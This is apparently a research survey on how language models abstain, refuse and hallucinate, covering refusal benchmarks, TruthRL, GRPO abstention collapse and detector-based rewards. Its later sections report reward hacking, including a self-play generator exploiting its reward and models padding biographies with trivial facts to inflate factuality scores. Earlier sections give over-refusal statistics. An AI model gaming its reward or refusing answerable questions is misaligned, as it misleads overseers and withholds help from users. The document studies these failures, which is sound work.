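For the single-document set, the researchers chose 100 original questions that all the leading models in the study had answered correctly. A refusal by one of these models is therefore close to a false refusal in the strict sense, since the model could answer the question before the alteration. The slight alteration may still have made some questions harder.

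Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy on single documents, 73.0%, but dropped to 36.1% with several documents, where DeepSeek-R1 led with 47.4%. A refusal counted as correct only if the model also gave the right reason for it, so these scores understate how often models noticed that something was wrong.

GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases that called for refusal, but it refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. Its high F1 for detecting when to refuse is misleading because about two-thirds of the single-document cases call for refusal, so a program that always refused would have an F1 of 0.80. GPT-4o's two error rates imply an F1 of at most about 0.85.

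Across models, false and missed refusals had a correlation of −0.78, so models that made fewer of one error tended to make more of the other. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning changed its refusal accuracy by less than one point, a smaller effect than reasoning training had in AbstentionBench.

### Recognizing an abstention

All these rates depend on recognizing abstentions correctly. Hintsanen counted a response as an abstention if it began with the word "ABSTAIN", and Nguyen and colleagues used a list of first tokens that typically begin one. Such rules are easy to run and repeatable, and they work well when the prompt prescribes the wording. In ordinary conversation, a keyword rule can miss "The passage gives no date" and wrongly flag "I don't know why people dispute this, but it was 1813".

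An LLM judge handles varied wording better, but it needs a definition of abstention, and benchmarks define it differently. AbstentionBench counts a reply as an abstention if it expresses enough uncertainty, presents several points of view, or gives an approximate answer with a warning that it may be out of date. A model can therefore guess and still get credit for abstaining. A vague answer that the judge can't verify counts as a hallucination on PreciseWikiQA but may count as not attempted on SimpleQA.

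The AbstentionBench judge, Llama 3.1 8B, matched human labels on 88% of responses and missed 17% of the abstentions. Its prompt includes the label showing whether the model should have abstained. The prompt also includes a warning that this label may be wrong, but the label could still bias the judge's verdicts on borderline replies and make models look better at choosing when to abstain. The human annotators had a separate category for partial abstentions, while the judge gives only a yes-or-no verdict.

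Bang and colleagues give an example that is hard to classify as an abstention or a hallucination. When asked about an invented plant, a Claude model named its genus, described it as a flowering plant native to Mexico, and added that this was all it could confidently provide. The closing caveat sounds like an abstention, but the model made up everything before it.

### A coding scheme

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by recording what a reply contains before deciding how to score it. The table lists nine proposed codes. In every row but the last, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* came out, and the reference answer is 1813.

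| Code | Example reply | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "1813." | Answered, right |
| Right, hedged | "Probably 1813, but I'd check." | Answered, right, with a hedge |
| Wrong | "1815." | Answered, wrong |
| Wrong, hedged | "I think 1815, though I'm not sure." | Answered, wrong, with a hedge |
| Partial | "In the 1810s." | Separate count |
| Evasive | "It's one of Austen's best-loved novels." | Separate count |
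| Admits ignorance | "I don't know the year." | Abstained |
| Refuses for another reason | "I can't discuss published books." | Abstained, separate count |
| Corrects the question | "Brontë didn't write it. Austen did." | Right if the question assumed something false, otherwise wrong |

A reply that mixes abstention with false claims, like the one about the plant, counts as wrong. The person coding the replies shouldn't know whether the question called for abstention or which method produced the reply, and a second person should code a random sample of the replies.

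Evaluations should count partial and evasive replies separately because an intervention can turn wrong answers into vague ones. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, wrong answers fall from 30 to 20 while evasive replies rise from 2 to 12. The error rate falls by a third if evasive replies count as abstentions, but stays at 32% if they count as errors. Reporting both rates shows how much of the improvement depends on this choice.

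### What users think of "I am unable to answer"

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied how people react to refusals. Their 599 participants, all in the United States, each rated 18 replies to general-knowledge questions on scales from 1 to 5. The researchers had prepared every reply in advance but displayed it as though an AI were typing it. Of the five groups, one saw no refusals, two saw 2, and two saw 4. In one group of each pair, the refusals included a brief reason, either too little relevant information or conflicting information.

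Participants were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than correct ones. Giving a reason for refusing raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when there were 2 of them, but with 4, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant.

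Overall ratings of the system did not differ significantly between the groups, except among people with a strong desire for definite answers, who rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others. These people were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones.

The published rating differences put correct answers about 2.3 points above refusals and false answers about 1.6 points above refusals. If a correct answer scores 1 and an abstention 0, a false answer would score about 0.7, but every penalty discussed so far would give it a negative score. A company that set its threshold by these ratings would never withhold an answer. Nahar and colleagues warn that a model trained on such preferences may learn to guess.

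But satisfaction straight after reading an answer is a poor measure of the harm an error does. The participants didn't have to act on the answers, and nobody told them which ones were false until the study was over. Half of the answers given were also false in every group, so the refusals improved reliability no more than random withholding would. A working detector would leave users with more reliable answers, and this study can't show whether they would notice or value that.

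Refusals, like wrong answers, vary in how much harm they do, depending on what the user has to do next. Someone who can look up a date in a minute loses little from a refusal, while someone with no other source may lose a great deal. The study suggests that occasional refusals needn't damage a system's reputation, at least up to the 22% it tested, but Llama 3.1 405B's refusal rate on PreciseWikiQA was more than twice that.

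## TruthRL and post-hoc selection compared at equal coverage

Developers can make a model abstain by applying a threshold to a detector's scores after the model has answered (post-hoc selection) or by training the model to output "I don't know" (abstention training). A threshold is easier to adjust, but training can also improve the answers, which a threshold can't do.

### TruthRL's reward and results

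*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning with rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. (The Wei who led the SimpleQA study is a different person.) An LLM judge assigns the rewards by comparing each answer with a reference, so they don't depend on a detector's score. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct.

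The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several responses to each question and compares them:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. In a group of one wrong answer and one abstention, the average reward is −0.5, so the abstention gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer gets −1. If abstentions also earned a reward of −1, the two responses would tie and the model would learn nothing from them. In a group of one correct answer and one abstention, the abstention gets an advantage of −1. Whether training makes "I don't know" more or less likely therefore depends on whether the model's other attempts succeed.

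The paper's main result is for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt. The table gives percentages of all questions. The third row is for a version of the model that the researchers trained for accuracy alone, and the last row is calculated from the first row.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
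| TruthRL | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| Trained for accuracy alone | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Before training, answers withheld at random | 40.2 | 35.8 | 24.0 |

Random withholding accounts for about 8 of the 24 points by which wrong answers fell. The "truthfulness" score, right answers minus wrong ones, rose from 5.3 to 37.2. This score is also the average training reward, so it favours TruthRL over methods with other aims.

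The number of right answers also rose, so TruthRL did more than filter answers. That gain depended on the documents. Without them, right answers fell from 32.1% to 31.0% and wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%, averaged over four question sets. Even with documents, the model scored −0.9 on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, which is slightly worse than refusing every question.

### Why one score can't compare the two approaches

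Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right. The other answers 80% and gets 90% right. Out of 10,000 questions, the cautious model gives 495 right answers and 5 wrong, while the other gives 7,200 right and 800 wrong. The first model has the lower error rate (0.05% against 8%), and the second has the higher accuracy (72% against 4.95%). Neither measure shows which model is better at choosing what to withhold, because the second might also be 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

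With post-hoc selection, a researcher can check this. Sort the N answers by confidence, keep the top k, and compute the risk among them, R. Plotting R against the coverage k/N for every k gives the risk–coverage curve. The area under it, AURC, is the average of these risks, and lower is better:

AURC = (1/N) Σ R

Suppose five answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. As each answer is added in that order, the risk is 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, so AURC, the average of these risks, is about 0.20. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as the expected risk when coverage is picked at random.

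AURC gives heavy weight to the most confident answers. If the first error in the example moves from third place to first, AURC jumps to 0.50. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) therefore averages the overall error rate instead of the risk. With accuracy a, that area is:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

The formula also shows that such areas depend on both the detector's ranking and the model's accuracy, so a more accurate model gets a better area even if its detector ranks answers no better.

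An abstention-trained model has no risk-coverage curve, so Zhang and colleagues compare risks at equal coverage. If the trained model answers k questions, they measure the post-hoc system's risk on its k most confident answers.

### Better answers or better withholding

At equal coverage, a method can make fewer errors only by answering better or by withholding more of the wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues separate the two by comparing each question before and after the intervention. Of N questions, let W be the number the original model gets wrong. The intervention fixes F of these answers, breaks B answers that were right, and withholds H that were wrong:

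wrong answers left = W − (F − B) − H

Dividing by the number of questions answered, cN, where c is coverage, gives the risk:

risk = (W/N)/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

G_ans is (F − B)/cN, the net gain from better answers. G_dis is H/((1 − c)N), the share of withheld answers that were wrong.

In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model got 30 wrong and the detector withheld 40 answers, 24 of them wrong. G_ans is 0 and G_dis is 0.6, so the risk is 0.5 − 0 − 0.4, or 10%. If a trained model withheld the same 40 but also corrected three of the other 60 answers and got one wrong that had been right, G_ans would be 2/60 and the risk would fall to 6.7%.

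The next table applies the equation to Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA. The original model got 39.8% of the questions wrong, and TruthRL answered 72.7% of the questions. All figures are in percentage points.

| | Starting term | Better answers | Withholding | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 54.7 | −6.1 | −32.4 | 16.2 |
| Semantic entropy on the original model | 54.7 | 0 | −32.6 | 22.1 |

TruthRL's advantage here comes entirely from its better answers. The same held on average over nine settings (three models and three question sets). The share of withheld answers that were wrong was 84.29% for TruthRL, 84.64% for semantic entropy, 74.84% for P(True) and 59.47% for average token probability. Judging by the original models' error rates, random withholding would have reached about 55%, so token probability barely helped. TruthRL's risk averaged 26.9%, against 31.3% for semantic entropy. Its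 better answers lowered risk by about 5 points, while its slightly worse withholding raised it by 0.7.

The equation scores an abstention based on what the original model would have answered. If the model learned a fact during training but still abstained, the equation counts that as a good abstention, which may make TruthRL look better than it is.

### Training for accuracy, then selecting

If TruthRL's advantage lies in its answers, a developer could train for accuracy alone and leave abstention to a detector. Judging by Wei and colleagues' figures, this could work. To match TruthRL on CRAG, the detector would have to withhold about 24 of the accuracy-trained model's answers per 100 questions, and about 20 of those (84%) would have to be wrong. In the TriviaQA example, 87% of the answers withheld using semantic entropy were wrong, at similar coverage and a similar starting error rate.

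Zhang and colleagues tested this recipe, which they call TAPS, on Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models answered from memory, and every method trained on the same 5,000 or 10,000 questions per set. Different language models graded the training and the test, so a method couldn't raise its test score by exploiting the training judge's weaknesses. The test judge agreed with people on 91% of 300 sampled outputs. Nearly all its errors were right answers that it rejected, and it did this at about the same rate before training, after accuracy training and after TruthRL.

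The comparison also included R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to state whether it is sure, and the method from *UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which adjusts the incentive to abstain during training. The table gives the average risk at each trained method's coverage. The TruthRL row averages three versions with different rewards for abstaining.

| Trained method | Its own risk | Semantic entropy, original model | Probe, original model | Semantic entropy, TAPS | Probe, TAPS |
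|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 27.4% | 31.2% | 31.4% | 27.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a detector on the untrained model, but TruthRL was harder to beat. TAPS with a probe had a mean risk 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's and won 17 of 27 comparisons. But nine of those wins came from Qwen3 8B, a reasoning model, where its lead averaged 5 points. On the other two models, it won 8 of 18 and its mean risk was 0.3 points higher. The 27 comparisons are also far from independent, because the three versions of TruthRL behave similarly. The results better support the claim that post-hoc selection can match TruthRL while keeping coverage adjustable than the claim that it is generally better.

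Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but it often damaged the confidence signals of Llama 3.1 8B, so semantic entropy and P(True) ranked its answers less well. A probe refitted after training held up better. A developer who retrains a model therefore needs to retest its detector and possibly refit it.

### Why trained models settle at one answer rate

The three versions of TruthRL earned −0.5, 0 or 0.5 for abstaining. To maximize expected reward, they should have answered only when their confidence was above 25%, 50% and 75% respectively, and so at very different rates. Yet in eight of nine settings their coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points, and a higher reward for abstaining did not always lead to more abstention. In another test, on Qwen2.5 7B, coverage was nearly complete with an abstention reward of −1, dropped sharply at −0.9, and changed little from there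 up to 0, even though a reward of −0.9 should have discouraged only answers with less than a 5% chance of being right.

GRPO's rescaling may explain the jump. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap between their rewards, so a gap of 0.1 produces the same advantages as a gap of 1. The advantages are zero only when the gap is zero.

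*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that when all but one of a group's responses are abstentions, the remaining answer's advantage doesn't depend on the penalty for errors. In a group of G responses, that advantage is √(G − 1) if the answer is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong. A lone wrong answer in a group of eight therefore gets −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. Once answers are that rare, every penalty has the same effect as a penalty of 1, so the model learns to answer when it has at least a 50% chance of being right, even if the penalty is 9 and the threshold should be 90%.

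They also explain why a model that has nearly stopped answering tends to stay that way. Let p be its probability of answering a question, v the log-odds of p, and m the average reward for answering. The push from the reward on v is:

p(1 − p) × m

Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, whose log-odds were v₀. Its pull back is proportional to:

p(1 − p) × (v − v₀)

The shared factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand, so both forces become very weak when the model rarely answers. It then hardly ever produces an answer that could earn a reward. The pressure to abstain on hard questions also spreads to easy ones, because the model uses the same parameters for all questions.

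Che and colleagues showed this with Qwen2.5 1.5B. On 500 questions that the model usually got right, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. Removing the reward signal from the hard questions prevented the collapse. A 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps but recovered after more than 6,000, in a single run.

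These experiments were designed to provoke a collapse. Answering everything lost points on average, and the model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token. TruthRL's models kept answering, at rates from 19% to 92% depending on the model and question set. The range of answer rates also need not be narrow. In Wei and colleagues' own test on CRAG, the same three rewards produced abstention rates of 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7%. *Honesty over Accuracy* also obtained models ranging from bold to cautious by varying the penalty for errors on logic puzzles, mathematics and medical questions. But each new answer rate still requires another training run.

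The grader can also cause a collapse. When Wei and colleagues replaced the LLM judge with a simple rule, TruthRL abstained on about 96% of questions and got essentially none right. A rule that rejects correct answers in unfamiliar wording could make abstaining earn more reward than answering, though the paper doesn't establish that this was the cause.

Attempted fixes have had mixed results. Zeng and colleagues found that a fixed reward for abstaining pushed Llama 3.1 8B towards refusing every mathematics problem, while Qwen3 8B, which solved most of them, hardly ever abstained. Some of Llama's caution was warranted, since it solved only 19% of the problems before training. Their remedy, UCPO, did poorly in the matched comparison. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the incentive to abstain on questions where most attempts fail. It beat TruthRL's reward on 17 of 31 datasets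 in a single training run.

Another idea is to state the threshold in the prompt during training, so that one model learns to handle different thresholds. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried this and found that the refusal rate did not change with the stated threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a new training method for the same purpose.

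Che and colleagues instead take abstention out of training, as TAPS does. Their model always answers and reports its confidence, and the operator applies the threshold afterwards. The training reward combines the Brier score with a larger bonus for correct answers. Without the bonus, a model could improve its score on hard questions by answering them wrongly on purpose and reporting 0% confidence.

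### What the comparison leaves out

Zhang and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on questions with one short answer. In a long reply, a threshold on the whole text would discard many correct statements to remove one doubtful date. A trained model could in principle leave out just the date, but this comparison can't show whether it would.

The probe also needs graded answers from the model it will monitor. TruthRL's training needs reference answers too, so the probe needs no extra labels where both use the same questions. The need for labels becomes a problem with new kinds of question. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on the same question set each time, whereas Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG and tested on three other sets as well. Semantic entropy needs no labels, but it takes ten extra samples per question, and TAPS only tied with TruthRL when using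 it.

Zhang and colleagues also combined the two approaches by fitting a probe to the answers that TruthRL gave on Qwen3 8B. At low coverage the combination sometimes beat TAPS, but at higher coverage TAPS did better on two of the three question sets. The probe can only reduce coverage further, because there is no answer to recover when TruthRL abstains.

### Self-questioning and self-verification

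Matched coverage is also a useful test for methods that have a model check itself. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) uses only prompts to have the model list the facts it needs to answer a question, rate its confidence in each, and answer only if its average confidence reaches a threshold. On 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, averaged over 11 models, a threshold of 0.90 cut wrong answers from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions, with 87.6% coverage.

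Random withholding would have achieved 1.6 of those 4.2 points. The method selects better than chance, since the model otherwise got 31% of the withheld questions wrong, compared with 13% of all questions. But the model otherwise got the remaining 69% of the withheld questions right. With the study's ordinary prompts, the models answered everything, so there is no detector at 87.6% coverage to compare the method with. It is therefore unknown whether the method beats a simpler confidence score at the same coverage. Oddly, eight of the 11 models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, scored between 89.0% and 89.2% with a direct prompt, which suggests that something other than knowledge limited their scores.

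VeriFY, the method in *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026), trains a model to check its own answers. The model answers, generates a related question, answers again, and abstains if its answers conflict. Training skips the false statements in these examples so that the model doesn't learn them. The table compares this version on TriviaQA with self-consistency, which abstains when sampled answers disagree.

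| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Self-consistency | 74.0% | 11.3% | 85.3% | 13.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | VeriFY | 74.3% | 9.7% | 84.0% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Self-consistency | 58.4% | 2.1% | 60.5% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | VeriFY | 75.0% | 10.1% | 85.1% | 11.9% |

On Gemma, coverage is close enough for a fair comparison, and VeriFY has the lower risk. Even if self-consistency had withheld another 1.3 answers per 100 questions, all of them wrong, its risk would still have been 11.9%. As with TruthRL, the gain doesn't come from better choices about which questions to leave unanswered, since for both methods about 70% of abstentions fell on questions the original model had not answered correctly.

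On Llama, VeriFY and the self-consistency check have very different coverage. An operator could match VeriFY's coverage by applying the self-consistency check to a random 28% of questions and keeping the model's original answers to the rest. That would give about 74% right and 11% wrong, only one percentage point worse than VeriFY on each measure. Most of the difference between the two methods' results therefore comes from their difference in coverage.

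The paper's summary score doesn't show this. It combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of known answers that the model still gives. On Llama, VeriFY scores 90.3 and self-consistency scores 83.2. The original model, which by definition withholds nothing it knows, would score 91.5 by the same formula.

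## When the detector becomes the training target

TruthRL took its rewards from a judge that compared each answer with a reference. Most long answers have no reference, and having people or a large model check every claim during training is expensive. Developers therefore sometimes use a detector's score as the reward, and Goodhart's law then applies to that score.

### Three ways a score can rise

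*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, divides Goodhart's law into several mechanisms. In the mildest, selecting for high scores also selects for cases whose scores happen to be too high. A basketball team that picks players by height alone will get some tall people who play badly, because height predicts skill only imperfectly. Similarly, training on a detector's score favours the wrong answers that the detector happens to miss.

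The detector in the earlier example of 100 questions passed 54 of 70 right answers (77%) and 6 of 30 wrong ones (20%). Suppose its pass rates for right and wrong answers stay the same on harder questions, where only 10% of a model's answers are right. Of every 100 answers, about 8 right ones and 18 wrong ones pass. If training teaches the model to give only answers like those 26, in the same proportions, the pass rate rises from 26% to 100%, but the share of right answers rises only from 10% to about 30%.

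Training can also lead a model to write text outside the range on which researchers tested the detector. An AUROC describes how well a detector did on a sample of ordinary answers. After training, the model may write text that rarely appears in such a sample, like a paragraph that repeats one true fact ten times, and nobody knows how accurate the detector is on that text. *Embedded Agency* notes that this failure is harder to anticipate than lucky errors because it involves a sharp change in behaviour.

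Finally, training can change the form of the output. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses length as its example. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. Several hallucination detectors tend to score longer answers as more suspect, so training against one could make answers shorter without correcting their errors.

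### A generator that stopped hallucinating

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, used a detector's score to teach a model to write hallucinations. Their July 2026 paper aims to produce better training data for detectors that check answers against supplied passages. Human labels are scarce, and artificial errors from a fixed source soon become too easy to teach a detector anything. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same small model in turn, one as a generator and one as a detector:

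1. Fine-tune the detector on human-labelled answers from RAGTruth.
2. Give the generator a question with relevant passages, and instruct it to write a plausible but wrong answer.
3. Run the detector on that answer ten times. If it flags the answer in a share *a* of the runs, the generator's reward is 1 − *a*, or 0 if the detector never flags it.
4. Have the trained generator write a batch of hallucinations, and mix them with faithful answers from the original model. Train the detector on this mixture, with a reward for each correct verdict.
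5. Repeat with the improved detector.

An answer that the detector catches three times in ten gets a reward of 0.7, but one that it never catches gets zero, because it may be too hard to learn from.

The loop is weak because it labels everything the generator writes as hallucinated. One of the paper's examples is a question about when a certain English chemist died. If the passages give the year as 1919 and the generator also answers "1919", the detector will usually find nothing wrong, and the reward formula counts this correct verdict as a miss. One false alarm in ten runs is then enough to give the generator a reward of 0.9. The true answer goes into the next round's training data labeled as a hallucination, which trains the detector to flag correct answers.

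Yang and colleagues saw the generator exploit this, so they added a requirement that an answer pass at least one of two tests to earn a reward. An answer passes the first if it doesn't contain the reference answer, even under another name, and the second if it names a person, place or other entity that appears in neither the question nor the passages.

The generator then unexpectedly drifted towards trivial answers and refusals. A reply that describes the chemist as prominent in the mid-19th century passes the first test because it omits the year of his death, but it contains no false statement. The researchers then deducted a point for such replies, using keywords to recognize refusals and a language model to recognize evasive answers.

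The researchers trained the generator with and without these safeguards to measure their effect. They collected 500 answers from each version and checked ten from each by hand.

| Version | Really hallucinated, of 10 checked | Earned a positive reward, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Both safeguards | 9 | 91 |
| Tests only, no penalty for trivial answers | 7 | 277 |
| Penalty only, no tests | 0 | 500 |
| Neither | 0 | 500 |

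Without the tests, every answer earned a reward, and none of the answers checked was a hallucination. The samples are tiny, but chance can't plausibly explain a difference between 9 and 0 out of 10. It could easily explain the difference between 9 and 7, so the penalty's benefit is less certain. The penalty also left far fewer answers to train on. The paper reports an average reward of 1.000 for the versions without the tests, but its formula allows at most 0.9. The comparison measures the quality of the training data, not how much the bad data would have harmed a detector.

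With both safeguards, the detectors improved on human-labelled test data. One round of self-play raised the F1 of a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B detector on RAGTruth from 78.9 to 80.5. A version that writes out its reasoning improved from 70.1 to 74.3 after three rounds, about level with GPT-4o at 74.5. On a broader collection of 11 test sets, a smaller detector's score rose from 82.5 to 84.4 in two rounds, though FaithLens did better, at 86.4.

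Yang and colleagues also repeated the two rounds with a generator that never changed. The smaller detector reached 83.3 after the first round but fell to 73.6 after the second, well below its starting score. Further training against the same generator's errors made it worse at finding other errors.

The paper describes the method as working without external supervision, but the first detector was trained on human labels, and the test for missing answers uses the reference answers of an existing question set. Those reference answers were the loop's main protection against rewarding true answers as hallucinations.

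### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

A long answer can be partly right, so a single verdict on it is of little use. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual alternative, in which a language model splits the text into short claims and a checker compares each claim with Wikipedia or search results. The score is factual precision, the share of claims that are supported, which HalluLens also measures in its LongWiki task.

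Suppose a biography makes 20 claims, of which 12 are supported. The table shows two ways to raise its score without correcting any of the 8 unsupported claims.

| | Supported | Unsupported | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original biography | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Only the four safest claims | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| Original plus 20 obvious claims | 32 | 8 | 80% |

The four-claim version avoids errors by leaving out most of the person's life, much as a model can raise a leaderboard score by abstaining. The padded version still contains all eight errors.

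Jiang and colleagues point out that repeating "Biden is a human" ten times would earn a perfect score. To measure the effect of such padding, they trained Mistral 7B to write biographies full of obvious or repeated facts, and scored them with FActScore, a popular claim-level measure. The model's ordinary biographies scored 54.0%, those full of obvious facts 83.0%, and those full of repeated facts 78.0%. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 82.2% after being trained to state obvious facts.

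In another experiment, the researchers took ordinary biographies and made about half of the supported claims false. Once they added enough padding, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals.

Their remedy, CORE, selects claims before the checker sees them. It never keeps two claims if one follows from the other, so repetition earns nothing. It also gives each claim a weight based on how surprising it is, given some statements that are true of almost anyone in the same category, such as "this is a person":

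weight = −log P(claim given the obvious statements)

A claim that is certain given those statements has a probability of 1, so its weight is zero. CORE then picks the compatible set of claims with the highest total weight. With this filter, Mistral's ordinary biographies scored 49.6%, the uninformative ones 36.2% and the repetitive ones 21.9%, which restores a sensible order.

CORE does less to discourage omission, because a biography with four informative, correct claims would still score 100%. Jiang and colleagues also warn that CORE won't stop every kind of text that inflates the score.

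### Rewards for detail and relevance

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2025; not the team behind TRIVIA+) trained a model directly on a claim-level score. They warn that a model can raise its precision by writing less, and that rewarding it for detail can lead it to add correct facts that don't answer the question. When they asked an early version who Leon Wildes was, it said that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

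Their reward therefore has three parts. If an answer makes T claims, of which F are supported, it earns:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × preferred

The first term is precision, the second rewards detail, and "preferred" is 1 if an LLM judge rates the answer above the original model's and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights on detail and the judge's preference. The "+ 1" in the first term's denominator prevents division by zero. It also discourages very short answers, since an answer consisting of one true claim scores only 0.5 on that term, while one consisting of ten true claims scores 0.91.

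The claim checker, VeriScore, took about two minutes per answer, which was too slow for training. Running its steps in parallel on 32 extra GPUs cut this to less than five seconds.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations of the three parts. The table gives averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

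| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

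The model trained for precision and detail has the highest precision and far more supported claims than before training, so anyone who looked only at claim counts would have picked it. But it has the lowest win rate when GPT-4o judges the answers, because it had learned to add general facts that barely concerned the question.

Training for precision alone did not shorten the answers, despite the warning. This may be partly because of the "+ 1" and an earlier training stage that had taught the model to reason before answering.

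The paper's main results come from the model trained with the precision and relevance rewards, with the detail weight set to zero. That model still made 23% more supported claims than the original model and about half as many unsupported ones. Randomly deleting claims from the original model's answers until they had equally few unsupported claims would have left about 11 supported claims per answer, compared with 29 for the trained model. So by this measure, the model improved much more than it could have by saying less.

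Results varied around the average, though. Precision rose most on one set of especially hard questions, from 22.2% to 54.8%, but the win rate there was only 47.1%. Some answers may therefore still have contained padding despite the relevance reward.

Chen and colleagues used different language models to grade answers in training and testing, which makes it less likely that their model merely learned one grader's quirks. But both stages used VeriScore's procedure of extracting claims and searching for evidence, so a flaw in that procedure could affect both. No person checked the answers, and the researchers gave the estimated cost of $4 per answer as the reason.

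Later work suggests that a relevance term is not always strong enough to prevent irrelevant claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran several training methods, including FactGRPO, whose reward also combines factuality and relevance. For every method that gives long answers, about two-fifths of those answers contained "filler claims", which are supported but irrelevant. FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of filler claims because its factuality term outweighed its relevance term.

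Rewarding a model for answers that a judge prefers can also fail to keep those answers detailed. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model learned to avoid errors by giving brief, uninformative answers. To counter this, the researchers first rewarded it whenever a judge found its answer more informative than the original model's. This barely increased the number of claims, possibly because the original model's long answers contained so many hallucinations that the judge preferred the short ones. Rewarding the ratio of the number of claims in the new answer to the number in the original did make the answers longer.

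A model given source documents can also earn credit by copying sentences from them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) treats this as a fault in the reward, because copied text is supported almost by definition but may be of little use to a reader. The paper gives no credit for copied sentences or for sentences that the question alone supports.

### Rewards from inside the model

Rewards based on probes are cheaper than rewards based on checking claims by web search. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probe-based rewards to train Google's Gemma 3 12B to correct itself. They work at Goodfire, a company that develops methods for interpreting the internals of AI models.

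The training data came from Gemma's long answers to factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web and labelled the claims in those answers, and the researchers trained four probes on its labels. One probe finds the claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is hallucinated. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to keep, retract or correct it. The other two probes then grade the retraction or correction, and this grade becomes part of the reward:

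reward = probe's grade × legibility × relevance

The original Gemma model rates legibility and relevance. Good retractions are easier to write than good corrections, so the researchers also steered the model towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new model's text. The reward therefore depends on the new model's text, not on its activations. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and the researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

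The paper reports 58% fewer hallucinations, but this figure describes the trained model together with the probes that monitor it, which also choose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The reduction has three parts:

- 10 points come from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place.
- 35 points come from inserting corrections while the model is still writing, after which it makes fewer errors in the rest of the answer.
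- 13 points come from the corrections and retractions themselves.

Without the monitoring system, training reduced hallucinations by only 10%. Adding the monitor and inserted corrections to the untrained model reduced them by roughly 31%, more than half of the total reduction. Retractions also count as successes, though the reader learns only that a claim is doubtful. Of the hallucinations that the trained model still produced, the system corrected about 12% and properly retracted about 20%. The monitor missed the rest, or the response to them was poor.

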